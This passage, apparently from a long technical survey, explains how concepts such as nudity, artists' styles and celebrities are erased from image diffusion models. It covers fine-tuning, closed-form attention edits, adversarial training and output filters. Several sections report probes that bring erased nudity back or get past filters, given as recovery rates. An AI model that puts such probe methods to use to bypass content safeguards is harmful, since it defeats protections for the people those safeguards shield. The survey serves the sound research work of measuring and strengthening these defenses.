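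They solved this by training the model toward a substitute. In the digit experiment, they taught it to produce random pixels when asked for a 0, and it forgot the 0 but kept the other digits. They also proved that this must work under ideal conditions. If the original model fits its data perfectly and the new one fits the substitute perfectly, the average log-probability of the old images falls by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old images and the substitute. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a more different substitute erases the concept more thoroughly. Real models never fit perfectly, but the result explains why most methods of 2023 gave the model something to learn in place of the erased concept.

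Gradient ascent can nonetheless erase a concept from Stable Diffusion, but it also damages the model's ability to draw other things. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested the method on ten objects and three styles, and a classifier recognized the target in 0.6% of images. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, compared with 70% to 71% for the two versions of ESD. Fan and colleagues saw similar damage when they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget airplanes.

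### Drawing something else instead

In Kumari and colleagues' method, usually called Ablating Concepts, the developer chooses an anchor concept to replace the one being erased. To erase Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the researchers used "cat" as the anchor. They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 images from them. They then made a second version of each prompt by replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat". During training, the program adds noise to one of the cat images, and the model estimates that noise once with each version of the prompt. The model is trained to make its "Grumpy Cat" estimate match its "cat" estimate.

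The goal is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the images the model draws for the two prompts. For a diffusion model, this reduces to minimizing the squared difference between two noise estimates. If the estimate for "cat" in the running example is 0.4, the new target is 0.4, and guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.7. Guidance still steers the image toward a cat, but no longer toward Grumpy Cat. Because "Grumpy Cat" includes "Cat", the researchers also kept training the model on ordinary cats so that its images of them wouldn't change.

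The method took about five minutes per concept and worked on characters, painters and memorized pictures. Stable Diffusion reproduces some training images almost exactly when given the right caption. For eight such captions, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. The researchers could also remove a combination of concepts. After they removed "kids with guns", the model drew children without guns but could still draw guns separately. Images of other concepts changed little overall, with FID going from 16.35 to 16.99, but closely related ones sometimes got worse. Monet's style deteriorated slightly in some images after the researchers erased Van Gogh's.

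Choosing an anchor is easy for Grumpy Cat, but it is much less clear what a model should draw in place of violence or nudity. Kim and colleagues avoided the choice with safe self-distillation, or SDD, which trains the model to make the same estimate for the concept's name as it makes without a prompt. In the example, the target is 0.2, so the difference that guidance exaggerates is zero and the guided estimate is also 0.2. The name then has no effect, whereas under ESD it pushes the estimate away from the concept.

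SDD also keeps a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the weights being trained. This copy changes slowly, generates the practice images and becomes the finished model. When the researchers erased Van Gogh and asked for his sunflowers, the copy in training began to produce photographs, while the averaged copy still produced paintings of sunflowers, but not in his style.

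In the test with countries and "body", NudeNet flagged 1.7% of SDD's images. When Kim and colleagues erased all 20 themes on Safe Latent Diffusion's default list at once, it flagged 12.6% of SDD's images and 47.4% of ESD-x's. They suggest that ESD handles long lists badly because the directions away from different themes partly cancel out. In *Unstable Unlearning*, however, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that using SDD to erase several kinds of unsafe content damaged the model's ability to draw anything, and they left SDD out of their comparison for that task.

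### Changing fewer weights, or only the attention

Fan and colleagues introduced SalUn in October 2023, focusing on which weights to change. SalUn measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on pictures of the concept and freezes every weight whose effect is below the median. It then trains the remaining weights so that the model's estimate for the erased concept matches its estimate for some other concept, while ordinary training continues on images of the retained concepts. When the researchers chose the weights at random instead, the model produced noisy images and drew other classes less well, so the selection seems to matter.

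On the ten object classes, 99.8% of SalUn's images no longer showed the target, about the same as the 99.4% measured for ESD. SalUn also produced the fewest nude images on I2P of the methods compared. Suriyakumar and colleagues had much less success with it. After they used SalUn to remove automobiles, ships and birds together, a classifier still found the erased objects in about 83% of images, though the figure varied greatly between runs. They had chosen settings that kept the rest of the model working well, which may explain much of the gap.

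*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2023) trains the cross-attention layers to give less weight to the concept's name, rather than giving the model a new noise estimate to learn. The loss is the sum of the squared attention weights on the name. If the weight on "Elon Musk" in "a photo of Elon Musk" drops from 0.6 to 0.05, the difference goes to the remaining words, and the model draws a photo of someone or something else.

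The fine-tuning took as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds, and used a handful of real or generated pictures of the target. It could also correct a lopsided association. Stable Diffusion drew Daniel Craig for almost any prompt about James Bond, but after the researchers weakened that link, other actors who had played the part began to appear. The researchers acknowledged that the method struggled with abstract concepts and sometimes needed manual adjustment for each target.

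Forget-Me-Not was weak at erasing objects. Fan and colleagues found that 42.5% of its images no longer showed the target class, but the classifier had also failed to recognize the class in about 22% of images from Gandikota and colleagues' unedited model. For churches, the figure was 23.8% with Forget-Me-Not and about 26% with no erasure. The comparison combines two groups' experiments, so small differences mean little, but it suggests that the method left churches essentially untouched. The layers that draw a church apparently still work with much less attention to the word.

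### The claim that erasure was permanent

Gandikota and colleagues argued that an erased model was safe to distribute because even a user with its weights could not get around the erasure. They were right in the narrow sense that ESD, unlike the safety checker or Safe Latent Diffusion, leaves no separate code to delete.

Kumari and colleagues, who published in the same month, were more cautious. They warned that someone with the weights could train the concept back into the model, and that a determined search might find a prompt that produced it without any training. After they erased Van Gogh, for example, the model still produced *The Starry Night* when prompted with the painting's title. They could erase the title too, but they had to think of testing it first.

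The stronger claim holds only if an erased model fails to draw the concept whatever its input. ESD trains the model's response to a name, and the Eiffel Tower result shows that the training carries over only partly to other wordings. Someone with the weights can also bypass the text encoder or start from an unfinished image instead of pure noise.

The network would also have to lose the ability to draw the concept. Lu and colleagues distinguish between a model that has lost this ability and one that steers away from the concept when it recognizes the request. ESD-x seems bound to produce the second kind, because it doesn't change the layers outside cross-attention that help form the object. ESD-u changes those layers, but its loss measures only the model's response to the concept's name, and the model can reduce that loss by steering away.

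Anyone with the weights and enough pictures can teach a model a concept it has never seen, so no erasure method can rule out relearning. A reasonable standard would be that an erased model relearns the concept no faster than a model that never had it, and that training on unrelated pictures doesn't bring it back. Suriyakumar and colleagues later found that ESD did not meet the second condition.

Even perfect erasure would be effective only if people couldn't get the original model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been public for months when ESD appeared, so anyone who wanted the erased concept could download the original. Erasure could matter in practice only if a developer did it before releasing the model.

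## 2023 to 2024: rewriting attention weights to erase many concepts at once

A developer preparing to release an image model would usually have more than one name to remove. Stable Diffusion can imitate the styles of more than 1,800 artists, and the list may also include celebrities and politicians. Ablating Concepts needed five minutes per concept, so erasing 1,800 artists one at a time would take just over six days, which is slow but feasible. Damage to the model is a bigger problem, because each round of fine-tuning starts from a model that earlier rounds have already changed.

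Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HyperErase*, measured this damage by using ESD to erase nudity, three painters and ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another. FID rose from 17.84 to 171 when nudity came last in the sequence and to 199 when it came first. NudeNet then found at most one exposed body part, compared with 621 for the original model, but only because the erased model could barely draw anything. Erasing all 14 concepts in a single run raised FID only to 22.56, but a developer would have to repeat the whole run to add a fifteenth.

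### Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, usually called UCE, that calculates the new weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model. The paper has the same lead author as ESD.

In every cross-attention layer, one matrix of weights multiplies a word's embedding, the vector from the text encoder, to give its key, and another multiplies it to give its value. UCE replaces these two matrices and nothing else. The developer supplies a list of concepts to redirect, each with an anchor, and a list of concepts to keep. For each matrix, UCE finds the new weights W that minimize this loss:

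loss = Σ (concepts to redirect) ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ (concepts to keep) ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

Here cᵢ is the embedding of a target concept, cᵢ* is the embedding of its anchor, cⱼ is the embedding of a concept to keep, and ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector. The first sum is small when the new matrix maps "Van Gogh" close to where the old one mapped "art". The second is small when the new matrix maps the kept concepts close to where the old one did. For nudity, the anchor is an empty prompt.

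This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points. The loss is a quadratic function of the entries of W, so its minimum lies where its derivative is zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives a linear equation with this solution:

W = (Σ W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) × (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together span the embedding space. UCE guarantees this by adding a vector along each coordinate axis to the list of embeddings to keep. An earlier method, TIME, protected only general vectors of this kind, which discourage all changes equally. UCE's main addition is the list of specific concepts to protect.

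ESD needs training because its loss depends on noise estimates computed by the whole network, and no formula gives the weights that minimize it. UCE's loss involves a single matrix multiplication, so UCE can solve for the minimum exactly and finish the edit in less than a minute, without generating any images.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the old weights are the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The target is (1, 0), and its anchor, (0, 1), is also the only concept to keep. This example omits the additional items along the axes.

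In the first bracket of the solution, the target contributes a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the kept concept contributes one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second bracket adds up to the identity matrix, which is its own inverse, so the new weights also have rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). They send the target to (0, 1), as intended, and leave the kept concept, (0, 1), unchanged.

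A neighboring concept at (0.8, 0.6), perhaps a painter with a similar style, is on neither list. The new weights send it to (0, 1.4). It moves 0.8 times as far as the target did, because the edit acts on every concept's first coordinate, and the neighbor's is 0.8. This is how the edit causes side effects on unlisted concepts, which tend to be larger for concepts closer to the target.

Adding the neighbor to the list of concepts to keep helps only partly. Since (0.8, 0.6) is a mixture of the target and (0, 1), no matrix can fully redirect the target while keeping both the neighbor and (0, 1) unchanged. The least-squares compromise sends the target to (0.32, 0.68), so the erasure is incomplete, and the neighbor to (0.4, 1). It also moves (0, 1), which the edit had previously preserved exactly, to (0.24, 0.76).

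Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, which makes it easier to meet the requirements for all the concepts at once. On the ten object classes from the ESD experiments, Gandikota and colleagues found that a classifier recognized the erased class in 2.6% of UCE's images, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. Accuracy on the other classes was 79.8%, slightly above the original model's 78.2%, even though they had not listed any of those classes for preservation. UCE also removed most of the churches that remained after ESD, reducing recognition to 8.4%.

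### How many concepts UCE can erase

To find the limit, the researchers took 1,000 artists, erased some, and put the rest on the list to keep. They then tested the model on ordinary photo captions.

| Artists erased | Artists kept | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | – | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 10 | 990 | 15.56 | 31.48 |
| 100 | 900 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
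| 500 | 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

The model still worked well with 100 artists erased but had broken down by 500. The number of protected artists shrank as the number of erased artists grew, so the table can't show which change caused the breakdown. In a separate test with only ten artists erased, the researchers had to protect at least 500 others to avoid disturbing artists on neither list.

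A later test suggests that the number of artists kept matters a great deal. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used UCE to erase 100 artists while keeping only 100 others, and FID rose to 77.72. It had been 15.09 in the earlier test, which kept 900. The two tests used different artists, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. UCE can therefore erase 100 styles if the developer can list several hundred others to protect.

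According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), another closed-form method, EMCID, goes further and can make more than 1,000 edits at once. It combines a calculated update with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output.

### MACE

Lu and colleagues designed MACE, short for Mass Concept Erasure, to remove up to 100 concepts at once. It works in three steps, combining calculated edits like UCE's with a small amount of training.

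MACE's first step deals with the words around the target. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of an airplane" the embeddings of the other words carry traces of the airplane. Lu and colleagues showed that these traces can be enough for Stable Diffusion to draw the object. MACE therefore changes the key and value matrices so that the surrounding words produce the same keys and values as if the prompt said "sky" instead of "airplane". The calculation again uses least squares, with a second sum to protect other text. This step doesn't redirect the word "airplane" itself.

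The second step trains a separate adapter for each concept. An adapter is a small correction added to a weight matrix. Each MACE adapter is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so it has few parameters. Stable Diffusion generates eight images of the concept, and a segmentation program marks where the concept appears in each. Training then adjusts the adapter over 50 steps to reduce the attention from those regions to the concept's name.

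MACE concentrates this training on the later denoising steps, when a person's identity becomes clear. In the noisy early steps, portraits of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray are both still vague outlines of a face, and a change made there could affect images of anyone named Bill.

The third step merges the adapters. Averaging them makes them interfere with each other, so MACE passes each target's text through the matrix with that target's own adapter and records the output. It then solves another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that reproduces all the recorded outputs while leaving the kept concepts unchanged.

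For the main test, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws well enough for the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face-recognition program, to identify reliably. They erased 100 from the model and kept the other 100, generated 25 images of each person, and repeated the test with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognized | Kept celebrities recognized |
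|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| First step only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| Adapters merged by averaging, no focus on later steps | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| Adapters merged by least squares, no focus on later steps | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full MACE | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The averaged adapters erased the targets almost perfectly but also destroyed most of the other faces. Full MACE erased slightly less and preserved far more of the other faces. Recognition of the preserved celebrities still fell by about nine points, and these were the easier cases, because the researchers had given MACE their names to protect. The result is weak evidence of how MACE affects the thousands of famous people who were neither targeted nor protected.

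MACE did better than the earlier methods at this scale. UCE's results on the kept celebrities worsened quickly once it had to erase more than ten people, and ESD often produced pictures with no face. MACE's balance between erasing and keeping also worsened as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warned that this could be a problem when erasing thousands.

They also tested whether erasing a word removes its synonyms. With the original model, a classifier recognized an automobile in 95.75% of images when the prompt used "automobile", and in 75.91% when it used "car", "vehicle" or "motorcar". After UCE erased "automobile", those figures fell to 4.73% and 37.25%. With MACE, they fell to 6.97% and 14.22%. MACE's surrounding-word edit and adapters evidently generalize to synonyms better than UCE's redirection of a single name, though not completely.

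### What these edits leave untouched

Both methods finish by replacing the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, those matrices have about 19 million parameters, a small part of the network. Like ESD-x, both methods leave the layers outside cross-attention that help draw objects unchanged.

In the two-dimensional example, no text can produce (1, 0) after the edit, because the new matrix always gives zero for the first coordinate. But the later layers haven't changed, and they would still generate the target if (1, 0) reached them by some other route. Lu and colleagues compare each adapter to amnesia, which seems too strong a comparison for a correction that reduces attention to a name. Xiang and colleagues describe many erasure methods more modestly, as redirecting what the model generates when the text refers to the target.

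Results on nudity are mixed. UCE reduced detected nudity on I2P by 49%, less than ESD-u's 64%, as expected if much of the concept is stored outside cross-attention. But when Lu and colleagues ran the same benchmark, MACE produced 111 detections, ESD-u 123 and the original model 743. Editing cross-attention alone can evidently suppress nudity on ordinary prompts, though the images then match their captions somewhat less well (MACE's CLIP score was 29.41, compared with 31.34 for the original model). Testing with ordinary prompts can't show whether the rest of the network can still draw nudity, which researchers later tested by other means.

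In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) train only the first block of the CLIP text encoder and leave the image network unchanged. The training moves the encoder's final output for "Van Gogh" toward a random direction or toward a broader category such as "painting". The edited encoder also works in FLUX, a newer image model, without further training, which is convenient for developers. But because the image network is unchanged, a user can undo the erasure by restoring the original encoder.

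### Double projections

Researchers were still improving on UCE's formula in 2026, partly because it is fast and works with many model designs. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any model with linear cross-attention projections, whereas MACE depends on the denoising process and so doesn't work on autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece.

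In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the compromise in UCE's least-squares solution. They proved that for a single target, a kept concept moves at least λ times as far as the target, where λ measures how much the two embeddings overlap after adjusting for everything else on the lists. Listing a concept to keep reduces the damage to it but doesn't rule it out.

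The method allows only weight changes that have no effect on any kept embedding, and among those it picks the one that best redirects the target. Before this step, an optional projection builds the anchor by finding the mixture of a set of safe concepts that is closest to the target, so that the weights don't need to change as much.

In the two-dimensional example, with the neighbor (0.8, 0.6) as the only kept concept, the strict condition gives a matrix with rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33). This matrix moves the target all the way to (0, 1) and leaves the neighbor unchanged. But it also moves (0, 1), which is no longer on the list, to (1.33, −0.33), so protecting a close neighbor perfectly requires a larger change elsewhere here. If both vectors were on the list, they would cover the whole plane and no edit would be possible. Hundreds of coordinates leave much more room, and for long lists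 Zhang and colleagues protect only the main directions and accept a small, bounded error in the rest.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the usual ten object classes, the erased class was still recognizable in 0.8% of images on average, compared with 7.8% for UCE and 7.2% for ESD. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. Most of UCE's average came from two classes, golf balls, which were still recognizable in 56% of images, and cassette players, in 12%. Gandikota and colleagues had reported only 0.8% for golf balls.

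Preservation wasn't perfect in practice, despite the strict condition. The text encoder mixes in information about each word's position and the other words in the prompt, so the embedding that reaches cross-attention differs slightly from the one the method protected. On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided some of this problem by editing the embedding layers instead. Recognition of the erased class fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, compared with 23.9% for UCE, while recognition of the other classes fell by 0.6 points.

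These tests removed one concept at a time. The formula extends to several, but related concepts can still interfere with each other when erased together. *HOSE* (2026), which describes another projection method, acknowledges this risk and notes that concepts with similar meanings may share directions.

### SPACE and larger models

UCE has more trouble with larger models. The key and value matrices have 340 million parameters in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), about 18 times as many as in version 1.5. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) used UCE to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, but a CLIP-based classifier still recognized it in 86% of images, down from 100%. SPEED, which uses strict protection similar to that of double projections, did worse, at 92%.

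Novello and Tonello suggest that UCE spreads many tiny changes across these huge matrices. Their method, SPACE, adds the sum of the absolute values of all the new weights to UCE's loss, which favors matrices that are mostly zeros. No single formula minimizes the new loss, so SPACE repeats two calculations up to 1,000 times. It adjusts the weights to reduce UCE's loss, then moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of −0.05 becomes 0. This takes under two minutes and leaves 80% to 90% of the weights at zero, which reduces the storage they need from 630 to 188 megabytes.

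SPACE lowered recognition of Van Gogh to 72%, but it also lowered recognition of two painters it was not meant to erase, Picasso from 100% to 58% and Warhol from 98% to 74%. UCE had left both almost unchanged. Novello and Tonello describe SPACE as having the best balance between erasing and preserving, which is hard to accept for a run that removed more of Picasso than of Van Gogh. The damage may have occurred because the penalty applies to all the weights, including ones that other painters' styles depend on. It was not consistent, though, since Picasso stayed at 92% when the researchers erased Monet along with Van Gogh.

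The results on nudity were better. The number of SDXL images with exposed body parts fell from 61 to 16, compared with 37 for UCE. On Juggernaut-XL, a model of similar size, the strongest setting reduced the number from 78 to 19, compared with 55 for UCE, but images unrelated to nudity also changed more. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, the medium setting left nudity in 21% of images, compared with 18% for RECE, a successor to UCE that also targets inputs that bring a concept back.

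In HyperErase, Sun and colleagues used a second network to generate an adapter for each prompt, instead of looking for one set of weights for every target. They trained this network on ESD adapters for the 14 concepts. When it learned all 14 together, the image model produced 359 nudity detections, almost the same as the 357 from a model in which ESD had erased only nudity, and its FID was slightly better. Adding concepts later remained a problem. When the second network learned nudity first and the other 13 concepts afterwards, the count rose to 666, above the original model's 621.

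## 2023 to 2024: erased concepts return under other inputs

From August 2023, several research groups reported that models that no longer responded to a concept's name could still draw the concept from other inputs. Kumari and colleagues had warned that this might happen, and the problem affected all the leading erasure methods.

Researchers use probes to test whether a model can still produce an erased concept under conditions other than an ordinary prompt. Some probes use only text that a user could type. Others change the embeddings, the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which requires a copy of the model. In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds on a model from which ESD had erased nudity, using 95 I2P prompts. The model produced nudity in 3% of cases with the ordinary prompts, 36% and 43% with two text probes, and 86% with an embedding probe.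 The unmodified model produced it in 75% of cases with the ordinary prompts.

### Why this was to be expected

A prompt's embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Even with only 300 dimensions and two possible values in each, the space would contain about 10⁹⁰ points. ESD trains the model's response at one point, and UCE edits it at a short list of them. The Eiffel Tower experiment had shown that the effect spreads only partly to other points.

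The layers that form the image could also still draw the concept. In the two-dimensional example, the strict edit with rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33) sent the target, (1, 0), to its anchor. But the same matrix turns a different input, (0.25, 0.75), into (1, 0), from which the later layers would still draw the target.

Real models behave the same way. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Gong, Chen and colleagues used UCE to redirect "nudity" to an empty prompt. The edited model responded to the word with landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but it generated nudes again when given a different embedding. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that erasure had deactivated the neurons associated with the concept, but that unusual inputs could reactivate them.

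### AdvUnlearn: training against the worst input

One reply is to find the points where erasure fails and train there. Researchers had long done this with image classifiers, under the name adversarial training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, adapted it to concept erasure in a method called AdvUnlearn, which sets up two problems, one inside the other:

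outer problem: choose the weights that minimize [erasing loss at the worst input + γ × average change on retained prompts]

inner problem: the worst input is the one, close to the concept's name, that best brings the concept back under the current weights

The program applies ESD's erasing loss to the worst input instead of the name alone. Each change to the weights can create a new worst input, so for 1,000 rounds the program alternates between finding the worst input and updating the weights.

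The second term in the outer problem helps preserve the model's ability to generate other images. It is the squared difference between the new model's noise estimate and the original's, averaged over prompts unrelated to the target. Zhang and colleagues used 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", after a language model had removed any related to the concept. For nudity, they set γ, the weight of this term, to 0.3.

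They also tried editing different parts of the model. On prompts for which the original model always produced nudity, a text probe gave these results:

| Version | Nudity recovered | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD on the image network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with worst-case training, on the image network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same, with the protective term | 64.79% | 19.88 |
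| ESD on the text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn, on the text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Worst-case training of the image network helped but made its pictures worse. Adding the protective term restored picture quality but undid most of the gain from the training. Editing the text encoder instead gave a much better balance, probably because every written prompt passes through the encoder, so a change there can cover many wordings at once. The images matched their prompts somewhat less well than ESD's, with a CLIP score of 0.290 compared with 0.302.

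Erasing narrower concepts reduced image quality less. The probe recovered Van Gogh's style in 2% of cases, down from 36% with ESD, and churches in 6%, down from 60%. FID was better than ESD's in both cases. Editing the first layer of the encoder was enough for styles and objects, but nudity required changes to many more layers.

Training is slow because every round includes a search for the worst input. A round took 78.57 seconds on one graphics card, so 1,000 rounds would take almost 22 hours. A faster version with a cruder search cut this to 12.13 seconds per round, or about three and a half hours for 1,000 rounds, but recovery rose to 28.87%.

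A developer can at least reuse the finished encoder in other models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced recovery of nudity from 96% to 16%. It worked less well in two community models, reducing recovery from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper and from 83% to 43% in Protogen. The defense was also weaker against an embedding-level probe, which recovered nudity in 39% of cases and the other targets in 24% to 48%.

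### RECE: repeating the closed-form edit

Gong and colleagues wanted the same kind of defense without the long training. Their method, RECE, starts with a UCE edit. It then calculates the embedding whose outputs across all the edited matrices are closest to what "nudity" produced before the edit. Another UCE edit redirects that embedding to the harmless anchor, and RECE repeats both steps. Both have exact solutions, so RECE takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and 62 minutes for ESD on the same hardware.

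Each extra edit can disturb other concepts. RECE limits this by pulling the calculated embedding toward zero, because redirecting a vector of zeros leaves the weights unchanged. Without this step, the model soon became worse at drawing unrelated concepts.

On the full I2P set, the number of exposed body parts fell from 186 with UCE to 66 with RECE. Average recovery across three probes fell from 64.32% to 47.89%, a fairly modest improvement. FID rose from 1.82 to 2.82, but Gong and colleagues measured it against the original model's images instead of real photographs, so these values aren't comparable with AdvUnlearn's.

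After three cycles, the embedding RECE calculated no longer produced nudity, and the researchers stopped there because further edits would only have damaged the model. Yet two probes with access to the model still recovered nudity in about 65% of cases. RECE's calculation considers only the key and value matrices and finds one embedding per cycle, so it can easily miss others that still produce nudity.

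Erasing a concept by name also depends on what the model associates with that name. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 images with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "nudity", the detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one male one. RECE then removed 96% of the female body parts on I2P but only 82% of the male ones. Most other methods had a similar bias.

### STEREO: searching first, then erasing once

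AdvUnlearn and RECE both repeatedly edit the same model. Srivatsan and colleagues argued that the model must then resist a growing list of inputs while still drawing everything else well. Their method, STEREO, handles these two tasks separately.

STEREO's first stage alternates between erasing the concept and looking for inputs that restore it. This severely degrades image quality and leaves much of the concept in the model. In the nudity experiment, FID rose from 14.13 to 50.32, and the embedding probe still recovered nudity in 55% of cases. STEREO discards this model and keeps only the list of inputs.

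The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept once, using this training target:

target = estimate without prompt + push toward the anchor − average push toward the barred inputs

A push is the difference between the estimate with an input and the estimate without one. Suppose the estimate for one coordinate is 0.2 without a prompt, 0.5 and 0.4 for two barred inputs, and 0.35 for the anchor. The barred inputs' pushes then average 0.25, and the anchor's push is 0.15. If we leave out a step that rescales part of each push, STEREO's target is 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.1. ESD's target for the first input would be −0.1, so STEREO moves the estimate in the same direction but less far.

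Unlike the anchors in earlier methods, STEREO's include the target's name. An anchor for erasing parachutes might be "parachute in the sky". The push toward the parachute roughly cancels out, and the push toward the sky remains. Srivatsan and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 such anchors for each concept.

After erasure, the embedding probe recovered nudity in 4% of cases, compared with 86% for ESD, and the two text probes recovered it in 2% and 4%. FID was 15.70, compared with 14.49 for ESD. The embedding probe recovered Van Gogh's style in 17% of cases and tench in 10%, down from 68% and 97% in the original model.

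The combined target seems to matter as much as the search. With the same inputs and ESD's loss, the embedding probe recovered nudity in 36% of cases and FID rose to 38.06. With the loss from Ablating Concepts, recovery was 86%. When the researchers varied the number of inputs from the search, recovery was 46% with none, 8% with one and 4% with two.

Srivatsan and colleagues acknowledge that STEREO's repeated searches take more computing time than closed-form methods, and that it may have trouble erasing several concepts at once. The second limitation would be serious for a developer with a long list of names to erase.

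### Pruning the weights that carry the concept

*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* sets critical weights associated with the concept to zero. An erased concept can return when unusual inputs reactivate certain neurons. The method removes weights rather than the neurons themselves, on the reasoning that a neuron's activity depends on its inputs and on the weights that carry them. Removing the right weights should therefore prevent the neuron from being reactivated.

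The method learns which weights to cut by training with an existing erasing loss, such as ESD's, and developers can combine it with several kinds of erasure. It removes weights that matter a great deal to the unwanted concept, whereas ordinary pruning shrinks a network by removing the weights that matter least. SalUn also looks for weights that matter to the unwanted concept, but it retrains them.

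A weight set to zero contributes nothing for any input, which is an advantage over training on a list of inputs. But the erasing loss still measures the model's response to particular prompts. If the concept also depends on weights that those prompts hardly use, the loss does not lead the program to remove them.

### How far to trust a low recovery rate

Each of these results depends on the probes used, which can matter more than the defense. One probe recovered nudity from RECE's model in 13% of cases and another in 65%. Srivatsan and colleagues found that text probes recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn's model in at most 3% of cases, but their embedding probe did so in 66%. Zhang and colleagues had measured 39% with the same type of probe but different prompts.

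A successful probe proves that the concept is still in the model, but after a failed one, a better or longer search may still find it. Developers can also tune a defense to the test, even unintentionally. STEREO's first stage collects the same kind of input that the embedding probe uses, so its 4% score on that probe partly reflects training on similar inputs, although Srivatsan and colleagues used different example images for training and testing. Its low scores on the text probes, which were not used in training, are better evidence that the defense generalizes.

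*SuMa* (2025) also found that AdvUnlearn failed the embedding probe and that STEREO resisted it, though STEREO reduced image quality. The paper's own method tries to cover the whole subspace of inputs that represent the target, instead of a list of points. It maps that subspace onto the subspace of a similar concept, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. Its recovery rates were comparable to STEREO's.

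Erasure can also fail without an elaborate probe. *TRCE*, a 2025 paper, reports that erasure methods still struggled with prompts that imply a harmful concept without naming it, for example through metaphor.

### Espresso: filtering the finished image

A filter on the generated image avoids part of this problem because the concept has to appear in the image, whatever input produced it. In *Espresso*, Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) left the image model's weights unchanged and built a more robust output filter from CLIP.

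Unlike Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which compares an image only with barred concepts, Espresso also measures its similarity to a harmless counterpart, such as "robot" for R2D2 or "peaceful" for violence, and combines the two:

score = e^(100u) / (e^(100u) + e^(100a))

Here u is the image's similarity to the barred phrase and a is its similarity to the acceptable one. If u is 0.25 and a is 0.23, the score is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the filter replaces the image. The score depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so an image that becomes less similar to the barred phrase still has to be more similar to the acceptable one to evade the filter.

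Das and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to move the two concepts further apart, which took about nine minutes. For nudity, they used "clean" as the counterpart instead of "clothed", because "clothed" led the filter to block acceptable pictures with a little bare skin.

On ordinary I2P prompts, Espresso missed 14% of nude images, compared with 39% for an earlier filter called Unsafe Diffusion. Espresso wrongly blocked about 1% of harmless images. It missed 20% of violent images and wrongly blocked 8% of harmless ones. It did worse on vaguer categories, missing 42% of hateful images and 53% of disturbing ones. Four probes got nudity past it in 0% to 16% of cases, but one designed specifically for filters succeeded in 40%.

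Das and colleagues also compared Espresso with seven methods that change the weights. They used a separate, unmodified copy of CLIP to estimate how likely each final image was to show the barred concept. In the strongest probe, the average estimate for nudity was between 0.92 and 1.00 for the seven methods and 0.00 for Espresso. Because Espresso is adapted from CLIP, both may miss the same images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

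Ambiguous names interfered more with harmless prompts. Adding "Nemo" to the barred list lowered the score for how well these prompts still worked to 0.37, where 1 is best. The researchers suggest that CLIP failed to distinguish the cartoon fish from Jules Verne's sea captain. Changing the entry to "Nemo fish" raised the score to 0.97, though on a smaller set of prompts.

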